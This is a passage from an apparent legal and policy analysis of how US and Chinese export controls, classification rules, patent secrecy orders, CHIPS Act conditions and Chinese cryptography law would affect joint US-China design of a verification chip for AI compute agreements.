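### Does the exemption for people inside the United States still apply?

When BIS introduced its advanced-chip controls in October 2022, it exempted deemed exports and deemed reexports from the new licence requirement in section 742.6(a)(6). A US chip company could therefore keep Chinese citizens on its design teams in the US without a licence under that requirement, but it needed one to send its controlled design files to China.

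This exemption probably still applies, but the rule of November 2026 amended the same paragraph, so a company should check the amended text before relying on it. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) does not list ending the exemption in its opening summary of main changes. Morrison Foerster describe the rule as restoring earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, and those requirements included the exemption.

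Even if it does, the exemption covers only one of the controls on an AI chip's technology. These others remain:

- ECCN 3E002 covers technology for processor cores that can do several vector or multiply-accumulate calculations at once. BIS controls it for national-security reasons, and chip companies have long needed licences under it for Chinese staff. Its text leaves out technology that 3E001 already covers, so a lawyer could argue over some files for the most advanced chips.
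- ECCN 3E905, for gate-all-around transistors, can require a licence for a Chinese citizen who newly joins such work. BIS made some allowance for existing employees when it created the entry in 2024.
- ECCN 5E002 covers encryption technology.
- The ITAR cover any military technology in the design.

A simple control core like those in open-source security chips should fall below the 3E002 limits, so Chinese staff at a US company could probably work on the guarantee processor's logic. But they would often need a licence to see how the AI chip beside it performs its calculations.

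### The encryption exception for employees

Under Licence Exception ENC, the EAR's main exception for commercial encryption, a US company or its subsidiary may release encryption items and technology to a foreign employee, individual contractor or intern for internal company use, including developing new products. The company does not have to submit the technology to the government first. The exception excludes nationals of a few embargoed countries, but Chinese citizens can qualify.

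If a US company employs a Chinese cryptographer in California to design the circuits that encrypt the guarantee processor's logs, she can work on them under License Exception ENC. The exception can also cover her colleague at the company's Beijing subsidiary, because it allows exports to US companies' subsidiaries in China. What they create remains subject to the EAR, and the company needs a separate legal basis for giving it to anyone outside the company.

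An engineer from a Chinese university is not the company's employee, and commenting on a design on behalf of the university or the Chinese government is not internal company use. The company could hire him as an individual contractor, but if he passed the files to the university, this part of the exception would not cover that export. The exception therefore lets Chinese citizens help build the American side's chip, but does little to let China check it.

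### What Americans may not help with

Most of the rules described so far depend on an item that is subject to the EAR. Section 744.6 restricts what US persons may do even when no such item is involved. BIS extended the section to advanced chipmaking in China from 12 October 2022, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022). Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) notes that these restrictions apply to US persons anywhere in the world.

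In section 744.6, "US person" covers US citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone physically in the United States. A Chinese visitor in California is therefore a US person under that section, while still being a foreign person under the rules on release.

The chipmaking part mainly restricts shipping or transmitting items for use at a Chinese facility that makes advanced-node chips, arranging such shipments, and servicing the items. For logic chips, "advanced-node" means a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or non-planar transistors. Suppose an American consultant in Shanghai reviews a guarantee processor that a Chinese company designed entirely with Chinese technology. She can probably read and criticise the logic without a licence, but she probably needs one to send the final layout to a factory's 7-nanometre production line. She would not need one under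 this part if the facility made only 28-nanometre planar chips. BIS also exempts people who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, unless a Chinese company owns a majority of their employer.

Section 744.6 is broader when the work supports weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, covering any contract, service or employment that a US person knows may assist the restricted activity. An American could need a licence to advise the Chinese military's intelligence bureau about a chip that contains no American technology. China and the United States would presumably each want their own intelligence analysts to check a verification chip for the other's backdoors. Chinese analysts could examine a finished prototype by themselves if someone had lawfully exported it for that purpose, but American engineers could not help them without a licence.

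### Where the chip will end up

Verification chips would go into large AI data centres, which creates a problem under the EAR's supercomputer rule, section 744.23. The rule requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR, however simple, if the exporter knows that someone will use it to develop, build, operate or maintain a supercomputer in China. It also covers items for the supercomputer's components.

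The EAR define a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion operations a second) with 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops with 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is the volume of about 400 racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet. Nvidia's H100 can reach about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second using its matrix circuits, so roughly 1,500 of them would meet the threshold. Many data centres that an AI agreement would cover are larger than this. Some might still fall outside the definition, because AI chips can be very fast with 8-bit numbers but slow with 64-bit ones.

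A guarantee processor with a score of 8 could therefore need a licence because of the data centre it is going to. Design files could need one too, if the sender knows that the Chinese recipient will build the processor into equipment for such a data centre. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot avoid the rule by choosing not to ask.

This matters less at the research stage. If engineers are testing a general design and nobody has chosen a data centre, they can reasonably argue that they do not know of any supercomputer use. That argument becomes much weaker once a treaty or pilot names the sites. Early design work may therefore need no licence even if later deployment of the same chip does.

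The military end-user rule, section 744.21, also covers some items that normally go to China without a licence. The product list for China includes 3A991 chips and 3E991 technology, so the rule covers a signing-only guarantee processor and its circuit designs. It doesn't cover EAR99 items, such as a simple tamper-detecting mesh. "Military end user" includes the armed forces, the national police, government intelligence organisations and companies that support military production or operations. BIS lists some military end users, but an exporter who knows that an unlisted company fits the definition also needs a licence.

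The rule affects who could represent China in the project. The definition would normally exclude engineers from a civilian technology ministry but would probably cover staff of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police. If the Chinese military operated a data centre under inspection, even a simple signing chip for use there would need a licence.

### Partners on the Entity List

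An Entity List entry gives an organisation's name, known aliases and addresses, the items that need a licence, and BIS's policy for reviewing applications. For most Chinese entries, a licence is required for everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. Licence exceptions are generally unavailable, so an American company cannot use ENC to send encryption files to a listed partner.

The licence requirement applies if the listed organisation is the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user. It still applies when a file is sent to an unlisted university if the sender knows that Huawei will use it.

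American engineers can still receive a specification from a listed company, ask it general questions and share published material that is not subject to the EAR. A listed company could therefore send its design to Americans for criticism, but they would often need a licence to explain in detail what was wrong with it. Special rules apply to work on technical standards.

BIS lists organisations, and some individuals by name, but an organisation's listing does not automatically cover everyone who works or studies there. A Chinese graduate of a listed university who joins a US company is subject to the ordinary rules for Chinese citizens. But a release to a professor who attends a review on behalf of that university is in substance a release to the university. The position is less clear if the professor says he is attending privately, but the company should assume that it needs a licence if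 he uses the university's laboratory or plans to share the results with colleagues there.

The following table gives the status of likely partners. BIS changes the list often, so a project would have to check the current entries.

| Possible partner | Likely role | Entity List status |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, including HiSilicon | Ascend AI chips | Listed since May 2019 |
| Hygon (a former AMD partner) | Processors and AI accelerators | Listed since June 2019 |
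| Cambricon | AI chips | Listed since December 2022 |
| Biren and Moore Threads | AI chips | Listed since October 2023 |
| Enflame, MetaX, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Alibaba's T-Head | AI chips | Not listed as of mid-2025 |
| SMIC | Chip manufacturing | Listed since December 2020 |
| Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics | Security chips and FPGAs | Listed since September 2025 |
| Institute of Computing Technology, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Processor research | Listed since December 2022 |
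| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | AI research | Listed since March 2025 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | AI safety research | Not listed as of mid-2025 |
| Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities | Chip design, security and AI governance | Not listed as of mid-2025 |
| University of Science and Technology of China | Security and quantum research | Listed since May 2024 |
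| Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications | Network security | Listed since December 2020 |
| Beihang University and the National University of Defense Technology | Computing research | Listed since 2001 and 2015 respectively |

The unlisted universities could provide strong reviewers for the guarantee processor's logic. Avoiding the listed companies would be harder when fitting the processor to a Chinese AI chip, because several of China's main AI-chip makers are on the list.

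Americans who use Huawei's Ascend 910 chips in a joint test, or help to service them, could break US law even if they send nothing to Huawei. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance that, in Morrison Foerster's account, created a presumption that dealings involving certain China-linked AI chips would violate US export controls. It named the Ascend 910 series, which BIS believed Huawei had developed or produced in breach of US rules. The guidance left some room for technical analysis of individual chips, such as destructive testing, but a working cluster of Ascend chips with American guarantee processors would go well beyond that.

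### The ownership rule that BIS postponed

The restrictions on a listed company do not currently extend to a legally separate subsidiary that is not itself listed. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains that this has historically been the case. BIS tried to change this in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which applies the parent's restrictions to foreign companies that are at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties.

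BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) describes this as an exchange for China suspending its export restrictions on rare-earth minerals. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the two governments extended their truce, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end date to 10 January 2027. The rule will take effect then unless BIS postpones it again or withdraws it.

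Stakes held by different listed parties are added together. If Huawei owned 30 per cent of a chip-design company and Cambricon owned 20 per cent, the company would reach the threshold. A company that reaches it this way is subject to the strictest requirements that apply to any of its listed owners, even if that owner has a smaller stake than the others. If Huawei owned 49 per cent and controlled the board, with no other listed owner, the rule would not automatically apply, because it is based on ownership rather than control. An exporter would still have reason to investigate such a company closely.

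The rule covers only foreign companies, so a joint company formed in the United States would not inherit its owners' listings under it, but would still need licences for restricted transfers to those owners and to Chinese staff. If the joint company were in Singapore, a change of a few percentage points in its ownership could bring every unpublished drawing under the licence requirement. The exporter would have to find out who owns the company, because BIS expects exporters either to resolve doubts about a listed party's share or to apply for a licence.

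### The Cadence case

A company can face criminal charges for selling to a listed institution that buys under another name. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design tools, settled with the Justice Department and BIS and agreed to plead guilty over exports to China's National University of Defense Technology. The university had bought the tools under the name Central South CAD Center, which was not in its Entity List entry, and employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew of the connection. Morrison Foerster reports a $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures for unlawful exports of design software and semiconductor design technology, though it does not name Cadence.

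A joint chip project would use the same kinds of tools and technology. Its managers could not rely on checking partners' names against the Entity List if their staff knew who was behind those names. They would also have to track equipment after it reached China. In January 2026 BIS settled another case, for $1.5 million, with a European company whose Chinese subsidiary had moved chipmaking items within China to a factory on the Entity List.

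### A new requirement by letter

Several provisions let BIS tell a particular company that a transfer needs a licence without first publishing a rule for everyone, so a project that follows all the published rules can still lose its permission to share a file. The November 2026 rule adds a similar power for items that might reach restricted data centres, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). In May 2025, BIS sent letters telling the main suppliers of chip design software that they needed licences for China. It withdrew the requirement in early July.

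*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that a June 2026 Commerce Department directive required Anthropic, an American AI developer, to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Customers in allied countries lost access without warning.

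Holland & Knight note that the AI Diffusion Rule included a control on model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model), but BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A product can therefore come under a licence requirement with little notice, even when no published control is being enforced against it.

A chip project would be vulnerable in a similar way if its engineers kept all their work in one shared repository. Suppose BIS decided that the guarantee processor's source code could help China build better AI chips, and told the American company in the project that every release to a Chinese citizen now needed a licence. The company would have to cut off access to the code for its Chinese partners and for its own Chinese employees without green cards. If it could not tell quickly who had access to which files, it might have to close the repository to everyone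 while it applied for licences.

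## What changes if the US government classifies the work, funds it or restricts its patents?

Export rules apply to a chip regardless of who paid for it, but other rules also apply if the US government funds the chip, tests it or receives a patent application for it. Classification would be the most serious obstacle, because the United States has no publicly known arrangement for giving China classified information. Secrecy orders on patent applications rarely affect private inventors, and a privately funded team can avoid them by not applying. The conditions on public money bind particular recipients, such as factories that took CHIPS Act grants, so their effect depends on who joins the project.

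### Who can classify a chip design

The present classification system rests on the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order keeps the four conditions of its predecessor, the White House's *Executive Order 12958*:

- an official with classification authority makes the decision
- the government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government
- the information falls into one of the order's categories
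- the official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security.

The president, the vice president, agency heads designated by the president and officials they delegate this power to can decide to classify information. A contractor cannot make that decision, but has to apply the agency's classification instructions to the files it produces.

The second condition protects most private work. If a company designs a guarantee processor with its own money, no agency can classify the design under the order just because the chip would be useful to China. If the Defense Department pays the company to design the same chip, the design is produced for the government, so an agency can classify it.

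Several of the order's categories could cover a verification chip, including cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities of systems relating to national security. Another is "foreign government information", which includes information that the United States produces under a joint arrangement with a foreign government, if the arrangement requires confidentiality. The order presumes that unauthorised disclosure of such information damages national security. So if Washington and Beijing agreed to keep their joint design confidential, American officials might have to classify it, and the American engineers would then need security clearances to read the project's files. An agreement that let both sides publish the design would avoid this.

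The order forbids classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. That might protect a mathematical study of how to count operations across many chips. It would do little to protect a finished enclosure, because designing one is engineering and hardware for policing an agreement with China is plainly related to national security. The order also bars officials from classifying information when they have significant doubt about the need, but engineers cannot enforce that rule in court.

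The government's policy for federally funded university research is to classify work that poses a security threat and leave the rest unrestricted. Agencies have not always followed it. The Congressional Research Service's *"Sensitive But Unclassified" Information and Other Controls* describes how, after the attacks of September 2001, they increasingly put labels and restrictive contract clauses on unclassified work. A university could therefore accept an unclassified grant for chip research and still need the agency's approval before publishing results or admitting a Chinese colleague. It should read the contract before promising a Chinese partner access.

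### An open design with secret test results

A design can stay unclassified while the government's knowledge of its weaknesses is secret. The US government already plans to test some commercial AI products this way. The June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs several departments to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models.

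Suppose an American company and a Chinese university publish the design of a guarantee processor, and the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a secret technique to extract the signing key from a prototype. The NSA can classify its report and the technique, but not the published design, because the government neither owns nor controls it. The American government then knows that the chip is unsafe but may be unable to tell the Chinese engineers why.

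The NSA could ask the company to change the circuit without giving a reason. The change would fix the flaw, but joint design is supposed to expose any choice that nobody can justify. DES, the American encryption standard, drew suspicion because IBM kept its reasons for parts of the design secret at the NSA's request. IBM had chosen those parts to resist an attack that was not yet public. When academics published the attack in 1990, it became clear that the choices had made the cipher stronger. A Chinese reviewer who received an unexplained change could not wait fifteen years to find out whether it was benign.

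When US agencies decide whether to disclose a newly discovered flaw to the company that can fix it, they follow a procedure that weighs the flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement against the risk of leaving it unrepaired. For a joint chip, they would also have to decide whether the company could explain the flaw to its Chinese partners. It would help if both sides agreed before testing not to request design changes they cannot explain, although both governments might then keep some flaws to themselves.

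### Giving classified information to China

An American official who wanted to show China a classified test report would need permission under the rules on foreign disclosure. Which rules apply depends on the information:

- For classified military information, the National Disclosure Policy requires the release to support American foreign policy and military objectives. The recipient has to protect the information about as well as the United States would, and the benefit to the United States has to be at least equal to the value of what it gives. A committee of several agencies decides on exceptions for countries that are not otherwise eligible.
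- For intelligence, officials follow a directive from the Director of National Intelligence.
- For government cryptographic equipment and techniques, a separate policy applies and the NSA has a leading role.

The protection requirement would be especially hard to meet. Allies normally sign agreements on how they will store classified information, who may see it and what they will do after a leak. The United States has no such public agreement with China. These agreements are usually meant to keep information from rivals like China, so a Chinese promise to guard an American report would not address the main worry.

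The defence authorisation act for 2000 forbids military exchanges with the Chinese armed forces that would create a national security risk through inappropriate exposure to certain subjects. These include the release of classified information and access to Defense Department laboratories. If China sent military engineers to review the enclosure, the Pentagon might be unable to host them even if the drawings were unclassified.

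The president can override most of the executive-branch rules by declassifying a document or authorising its release. Declassification suits a verification chip better than a secret exchange, because researchers outside both governments could check the information. But it is a poor option for the NSA's attack technique, which the agency may still be using on other chips. Officials might declassify only the fact that the flaw exists and a test that shows whether a repair works.

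### Secrecy orders on private inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government restrict inventions it doesn't own. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screens every patent application and sends sensitive ones to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent.

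A joint team could not find out in advance whether its chip would be placed under a secrecy order. The list of sensitive topics is classified, and the last readable version dates from 1971, according to Nestor's *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026). That version included solar generators and inflatable boats. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* names encryption among the subjects that screeners look for, so the guarantee processor's encryption circuits are probably more likely to draw an order than its operation counter.

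The latest official count is 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the USPTO's figures. The USPTO issued 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. The Navy and Air Force requested 281 of them. None of the new orders fell on private inventors, compared with 25 in 2023 and one in 2022. For the 2025 fiscal year, *Your patent sucks*, by the patent attorney Steve Hansen (2026), gives 18 orders on private inventors and a total of 6,543 then in force. The risk of receiving an order is therefore small for a private company and much larger for a defence contractor.

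The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three kinds of secrecy order. The first controls exports but leaves the applicant as free as possible to use the invention, and it permits filing in certain foreign countries. The second applies the ordinary handling rules for classified material. The third is a general order for cases the other two don't fit. Even the first, which is the mildest, would probably end co-development because it restricts disclosure abroad. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* lists patent-secrecy agreements with NATO and many allies, but none with China.

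In peacetime a secrecy order lasts up to a year, and the Commissioner has to renew it whenever the agency says the national interest still requires secrecy. The applicant can petition the USPTO to lift or loosen the order and can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The USPTO rescinds few orders (40 in 2024). Anyone who knowingly discloses the invention without permission risks a $10,000 fine and two years in prison, as Sierra IP Law explains, and the government can treat the patent application as abandoned. Inventors can claim compensation, but they have to prove their losses even though they weren't free to sell the invention. In 2015 the Air Force settled one claim for $63,000.

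Nestor argues that secrecy orders on private inventors may be unconstitutional restraints on speech, but few inventors challenge them in court. She also notes that since 2013, US law has given inventors more room to disclose an invention before they apply for a patent, so an order can arrive after the disclosure. This matters more for joint work than the constitutional question, because the Chinese engineers would know the invention before anyone wrote the application. An order could stop the Americans from sending improvements, but the Chinese engineers would keep what they had already learned.

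For privately owned inventions, the Act applies only once someone files a patent application. A project that filed no patent applications would therefore not face a secrecy order, though the export rules would still apply.

### One invention from Shanghai and Austin

Suppose an engineer in Austin designs a conductive mesh for the enclosure, and a colleague in Shanghai works out how to distinguish the electrical effect of drilling from that of ordinary heating. Their employers want to patent the combination in both countries.

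US law requires a licence to file a patent application abroad for an invention made in the United States, unless six months have passed since a US application was filed and no secrecy order applies. Article 19 of China's Patent Law requires a confidentiality examination before anyone files abroad for an invention completed in China. Under the Chinese implementing rules, an invention counts as completed in China if the inventors completed the substance of its technical solution there. Neither country's law settles every case in which part of an invention was made elsewhere, so cautious employers would assume that both requirements apply.

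If they filed in the United States first without the Chinese examination, they could lose the right to a Chinese patent. If they filed in China first without an American licence, they could lose the US patent and might face criminal penalties. The employers can avoid both problems by getting both clearances before they file anywhere:

1. The Austin employer petitions the USPTO for a foreign filing licence without first filing a US application. This is routine: the USPTO expects about 6,900 such petitions a year and normally charges $235. The petition has to describe the invention.
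2. The Shanghai employer asks the China National Intellectual Property Administration, the Chinese patent office, for a confidentiality examination and describes the invention in detail. The office has two months to say that the invention may need secrecy, and four months from the request to decide. It can extend each period by two months in complicated cases.
3. Once both offices have cleared the invention, the employers file in either country. They then have 12 months to file in the other and keep the original date.

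The first two steps are awkward because each discloses the whole invention to the other country's government. The petition to the USPTO would include the Shanghai engineer's method before the Chinese patent office had examined it. A petition is not a patent application, so it should not breach Article 19, but China's export and secrecy laws could still restrict what it contains. The request in Beijing raises the same problem for the Austin drawings. The American employer should check that its licence or an exemption covers that request as well as the later patent application.

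A foreign filing licence does not authorise the engineers to keep working together. The EAR exempt some material exported for patent filing, including a draft application sent to a foreign co-inventor for signature. Laboratory notes, manufacturing instructions and answers to a Chinese reviewer's questions are not exempt if they contain controlled technology.

If the Austin employer filed in China by mistake, it could ask for a retroactive licence. The USPTO expects 144 such petitions a year. The Chinese rules have no comparable remedy for a missed examination. If either government imposed secrecy, the employers could not publish the invention or patent it in the other country, although engineers in both countries would already know how it worked.

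A Chinese partner on a US national security watchlist might later lose its American patent rights. Esfandiari (2026), in *Prohibiting Adversarial Patents Act Would Limit Patent Rights of National Security-Designated Entities*, reports that House Republicans have introduced a bill to stop organisations on these watchlists from receiving or enforcing US patents. A project that included Huawei would do better to settle ownership by contract than to rely on a jointly owned US patent.

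### Factories that took CHIPS Act money

The CHIPS Act of 2022 pays companies to build chip factories in the United States. A company that takes a manufacturing grant must repay all of it if, during the term of the award, it knowingly engages in joint research or technology licensing with a "foreign entity of concern" on something that raises national security concerns. That term covers companies and universities organised under Chinese law, even if they are not on the Entity List.

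The Commerce Department's 2023 rule on the grants ties these security concerns largely to the classifications described earlier. It covers items in category 3 of the Commerce Control List that need licences for national-security or regional-stability reasons, certain specialised semiconductors, and any other item the department notifies a recipient about. Joint research on a 3A090.a AI chip would therefore put a grant at risk. Research on a signing-only guarantee processor under 3A991 probably would not, but research on a test version that uses an FPGA with very fast links could.

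Under the rule, "joint research" does not include work on technical standards or on the specification of a product that one party will sell to the other. A factory could therefore help write a standard for tamper-resistant enclosures, or agree with a Chinese customer on the specification of a chip the customer was buying. It could not use the exclusion for product specifications to run an open-ended research programme on the processor. The Act has no general waiver for the research bar, so a recipient would have to rely on these exclusions or ask Commerce how it would treat a particular technology.

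TSMC, Samsung, Micron, GlobalFoundries, Texas Instruments, SK Hynix and the packaging company Amkor all received manufacturing awards. TSMC's went to its Arizona subsidiary, so the award's terms would determine how far the research bar affects the parent company in Taiwan. Intel also received an award, but in August 2025 the government converted grants into a stake of about 10 per cent in the company, and Intel announced the end of repayment conditions on money it had already received. Intel would need Commerce to confirm whether the research bar still applies. Nvidia and AMD, which design AI chips but do not own factories, took no manufacturing grants, so the bar is more of a problem for fabrication than for design.

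### NASA, the White House science office and the laboratories

The Wolf Amendment is a condition that Congress has put in annual spending acts since 2011. Its recent form bars NASA, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Space Council from spending money to plan or carry out bilateral cooperation with China or any Chinese-owned company, unless a later law specifically authorises it. It also bars NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors at its facilities.

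An agency can proceed if it consults the FBI and certifies that the activity poses no risk of transferring to China technology or information with security or economic implications. It must also certify that it will not knowingly deal with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. The agency must submit the certification to Congress and the FBI at least 30 days before the activity. A meeting to schedule talks might qualify, but a joint design review would not easily meet the "no risk" test.

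The amendment does not cover the State Department or the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that sets cryptographic standards. It applies to bilateral work, so the science office could attend a genuinely multilateral meeting that included China. To sponsor the chip with China alone, the office would probably need Congress to authorise the project by name.

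Some of the Energy Department's laboratories have relevant experience because they build equipment for checking nuclear agreements. Since April 2025, however, the 2025 defence authorisation act has barred Chinese citizens from the non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia). The department can waive the ban for an individual if it certifies to Congress that the visit is in the national interest. Some members of Congress want to extend the ban to all of the department's laboratories.

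At the other laboratories, Chinese visitors need approval even for unclassified work, and the department restricts cooperation with China in sensitive fields such as AI and semiconductors. It also bars laboratory staff from joining Chinese government talent-recruitment programmes. A project could use these laboratories to test American prototypes and send unclassified results to a neutral site, subject to the export rules. Inviting Chinese engineers to watch the tests would be much harder.

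University cooperation is easier, but it is shrinking. *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* (Simon and Wagner, 2025) reports that papers with both American and Chinese authors fell from about 55,000 in 2017 to 45,000 in 2022. American papers with European Union co-authors rose by 21 per cent between 2017 and 2024, so the decline does not extend to all foreign partners. The two governments renewed their science and technology agreement in December 2024, with new terms on reciprocity, data security and disputes. But the State Department limited the agreement to basic research and said it would not support critical and emerging technologies, so it is poorly suited to chip development.

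### Investing in a joint company

If the partners formed a company, the Treasury Department's outbound-investment rules, in force since January 2025, would also apply. These rules cover American investments in Chinese companies that work on certain technologies, and joint ventures with Chinese partners wherever the venture is located. They normally don't cover a joint research contract that involves no investment.

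Suppose an American and a Chinese company set up a joint venture in Singapore to design a guarantee processor with a score of 8. The American company would have to notify Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal, because designing almost any chip is at least a notifiable activity. The rules would prohibit the venture if it planned to:

- design an AI chip that meets the 3A090.a thresholds
- make advanced-node logic chips
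- use advanced packaging, such as placing the processor and an AI chip side by side on a shared silicon layer
- develop chip-design software.

Ordering the small processor from an outside factory would not count as making it. But if the Chinese partner were on the Entity List, the rules would prohibit the venture even for the small processor. Treasury can exempt a transaction that is in the national interest, which is the most direct route for a project that both governments support.

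Congress wrote these restrictions into statute in December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. The Act adds technologies and countries and keeps a national-interest exemption. Treasury has 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations, and the existing ones apply in the meantime.

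## What does Chinese law stop Chinese engineers from sharing?

A project with every American permission would still need Chinese ones. Chinese engineers cannot share the cryptography that protects state secrets. They need a licence to pass on unpublished know-how about designing cryptographic chips or finding vulnerabilities. They may also need a security assessment before they send out detailed information about a data centre. They can usually discuss requirements, published algorithms and ordinary electronics. The rules on security flaws are the hardest to reconcile with joint work. A Chinese supplier has two days to report a flaw to the government, and Chinese testers may be barred from telling their American colleagues about it.

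Chinese rules tend to be shorter and broader than the EAR, and the ministries publish few of their licensing decisions. Engineers can therefore often tell that a rule could apply to a file, but not how officials would apply it.

### Three classes of cryptography

Article 2 of the National People's Congress' *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019), in force since 1 January 2020, defines cryptography to include "security authentication" as well as encryption. A guarantee processor that only signs a count of operations is therefore a cryptographic product in China. The EAR, by contrast, leave digital signatures out of their encryption controls.

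Articles 6 to 8 divide cryptography into three classes:

- core cryptography, which protects state secrets up to the highest level, top secret
- common cryptography, which protects state secrets up to the middle level, secret
- commercial cryptography, which protects everything else.

Article 7 makes core and common cryptography state secrets in themselves. A Chinese engineer could not show an American the algorithm or explain how the circuit works, and the Americans would have to trust a component they could not inspect. A joint chip would therefore have to use commercial cryptography. (The word "commercial" refers to the information it protects, so a chip that nobody sells can still use it.)

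This causes a problem in data centres that handle state secrets, because Article 14 requires core or common cryptography for state secrets that pass through an information system. If a guarantee processor in a Chinese military data centre kept a detailed log of training runs, and the military treated that log as a state secret, the joint chip could not lawfully protect the log on its way out of the building. The authorities could avoid this by keeping the log on site and deciding in advance that the certificate, which gives only an upper limit on operations, is not secret.

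The law is more open to cooperation on commercial cryptography. Article 21 encourages foreign investors to cooperate voluntarily in this field and forbids officials to force them to transfer technology. Article 23 promotes work on international standards. Article 31 forbids officials to demand source code from companies in the field, which should reassure an American partner. None of these articles removes the need for an export licence.

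### Importing, exporting and testing the chip

The State Council's regulations on commercial cryptography, *商用密码管理条例* (2023), set out the detailed rules and have been in force since 1 July 2023. Article 31 provides for an import list and an export list. The import list covers commercial cryptography that can encrypt and that affects national security or the public interest. The export list covers commercial cryptography that affects national security, the public interest or China's international obligations, whether or not it can encrypt. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Regulations on the Administration of Commercial Encryption including export licensing requirements* applies the encryption condition to exports too, but the Chinese text applies it only to imports.

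A signing-only prototype from California can therefore probably enter China without a cryptography licence, and it needs no US licence if it is going to an ordinary civilian recipient. A similar prototype from Shanghai might need a Chinese export licence. China's 2020 export list included security chips, key-management products and cipher-analysis equipment, with related software and technology, but whether it covered a particular chip depended on technical thresholds. The government has since moved these controls into its general dual-use system, and ChemRadar's *Updated China Catalogue of Dual-Use Items and Technologies Subject to Import/Export License* (2026) confirms that the current licensing catalogue includes items controlled under the Cryptography Law. Cryptography in mass-market consumer products is exempt, but a chip built for an agreement between governments would not be a consumer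 product.

The Ministry of Commerce and the State Cryptography Administration decide on applications together, normally within 45 working days. If an export would have a major effect on national security, the public interest or foreign policy, they must refer the application to the State Council. A chip for verifying an agreement with the United States could easily fit that description, so the decision might be political from the start.

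In *企业数字化转型过程中涉及境外商用密码产品的合规之道*, 傅, 周 and 谭, lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, explain that a company needs a licence to import listed encryption products, but that regulators have not settled how this applies to software downloads. An American company that sends encryption firmware to a Chinese partner over the internet would face this uncertainty.

#### Which algorithms would the chip need?

China has its own published algorithms for the three main jobs of a guarantee processor:

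- SM3 computes a 256-bit digital fingerprint of the operation count.
- SM2 signs that fingerprint with a private key, using elliptic-curve mathematics.
- SM4 encrypts the logs with a 128-bit key.

A signing-only chip would need SM2 and SM3 but not SM4. All three are in both Chinese and international standards, so American engineers can implement them without receiving anything secret from China.

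These algorithms matter most where Chinese law requires an operator to protect its network with commercial cryptography. The law does not require them in every product. Article 6 of 国家密码管理局's *商用密码应用安全性评估管理办法* (2023), the State Cryptography Administration's rules on security assessments, requires operators of such networks to use commercial cryptography and have it assessed regularly. 傅, 周 and 谭 warn that foreign products may fail because their algorithms do not match the Chinese standards. The same could happen to a guarantee processor in a large Chinese cloud company's data centre.

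The simplest solution is to build both countries' algorithms into the chip and sign each certificate twice, once with SM2 and once with an American standard. The certificate would then remain reliable even if one side had hidden a weakness in its own algorithm. However, this makes the circuit larger and gives each side a second set of cryptographic code to review.

#### Who may test it?

A laboratory in China that tests commercial cryptography and issues results to the public as proof must also qualify with the State Cryptography Administration (国家密码管理局) under Article 3 of its *商用密码检测机构管理办法* (2023). Article 6 requires the laboratory to be a legal entity that has existed for at least two years and worked in security testing for at least one. A foreign-invested laboratory must also comply with the foreign investment rules.

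A new joint laboratory in Shanghai could not certify anything publicly for its first two years. If it reported its results only to the two design teams, it might not need the qualification required for public certification, because Article 3 covers results that a laboratory issues to the public. An existing Chinese laboratory could then repeat the tests for the formal certificate.

### Is cryptographic chip design still on the restricted list?

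Chinese engineers also need to consider two sets of rules on technology exports, which overlap.

China's Export Control Law (in force since 1 December 2020) and Regulations on Export Control of Dual-Use Items (in force since 1 December 2024) require a licence to export listed goods, technology and services, including technical data. Article 12 of the law also requires a licence for unlisted items if the exporter knows, or should know, that the export could endanger China's national security or interests, or contribute to weapons of mass destruction or terrorism.

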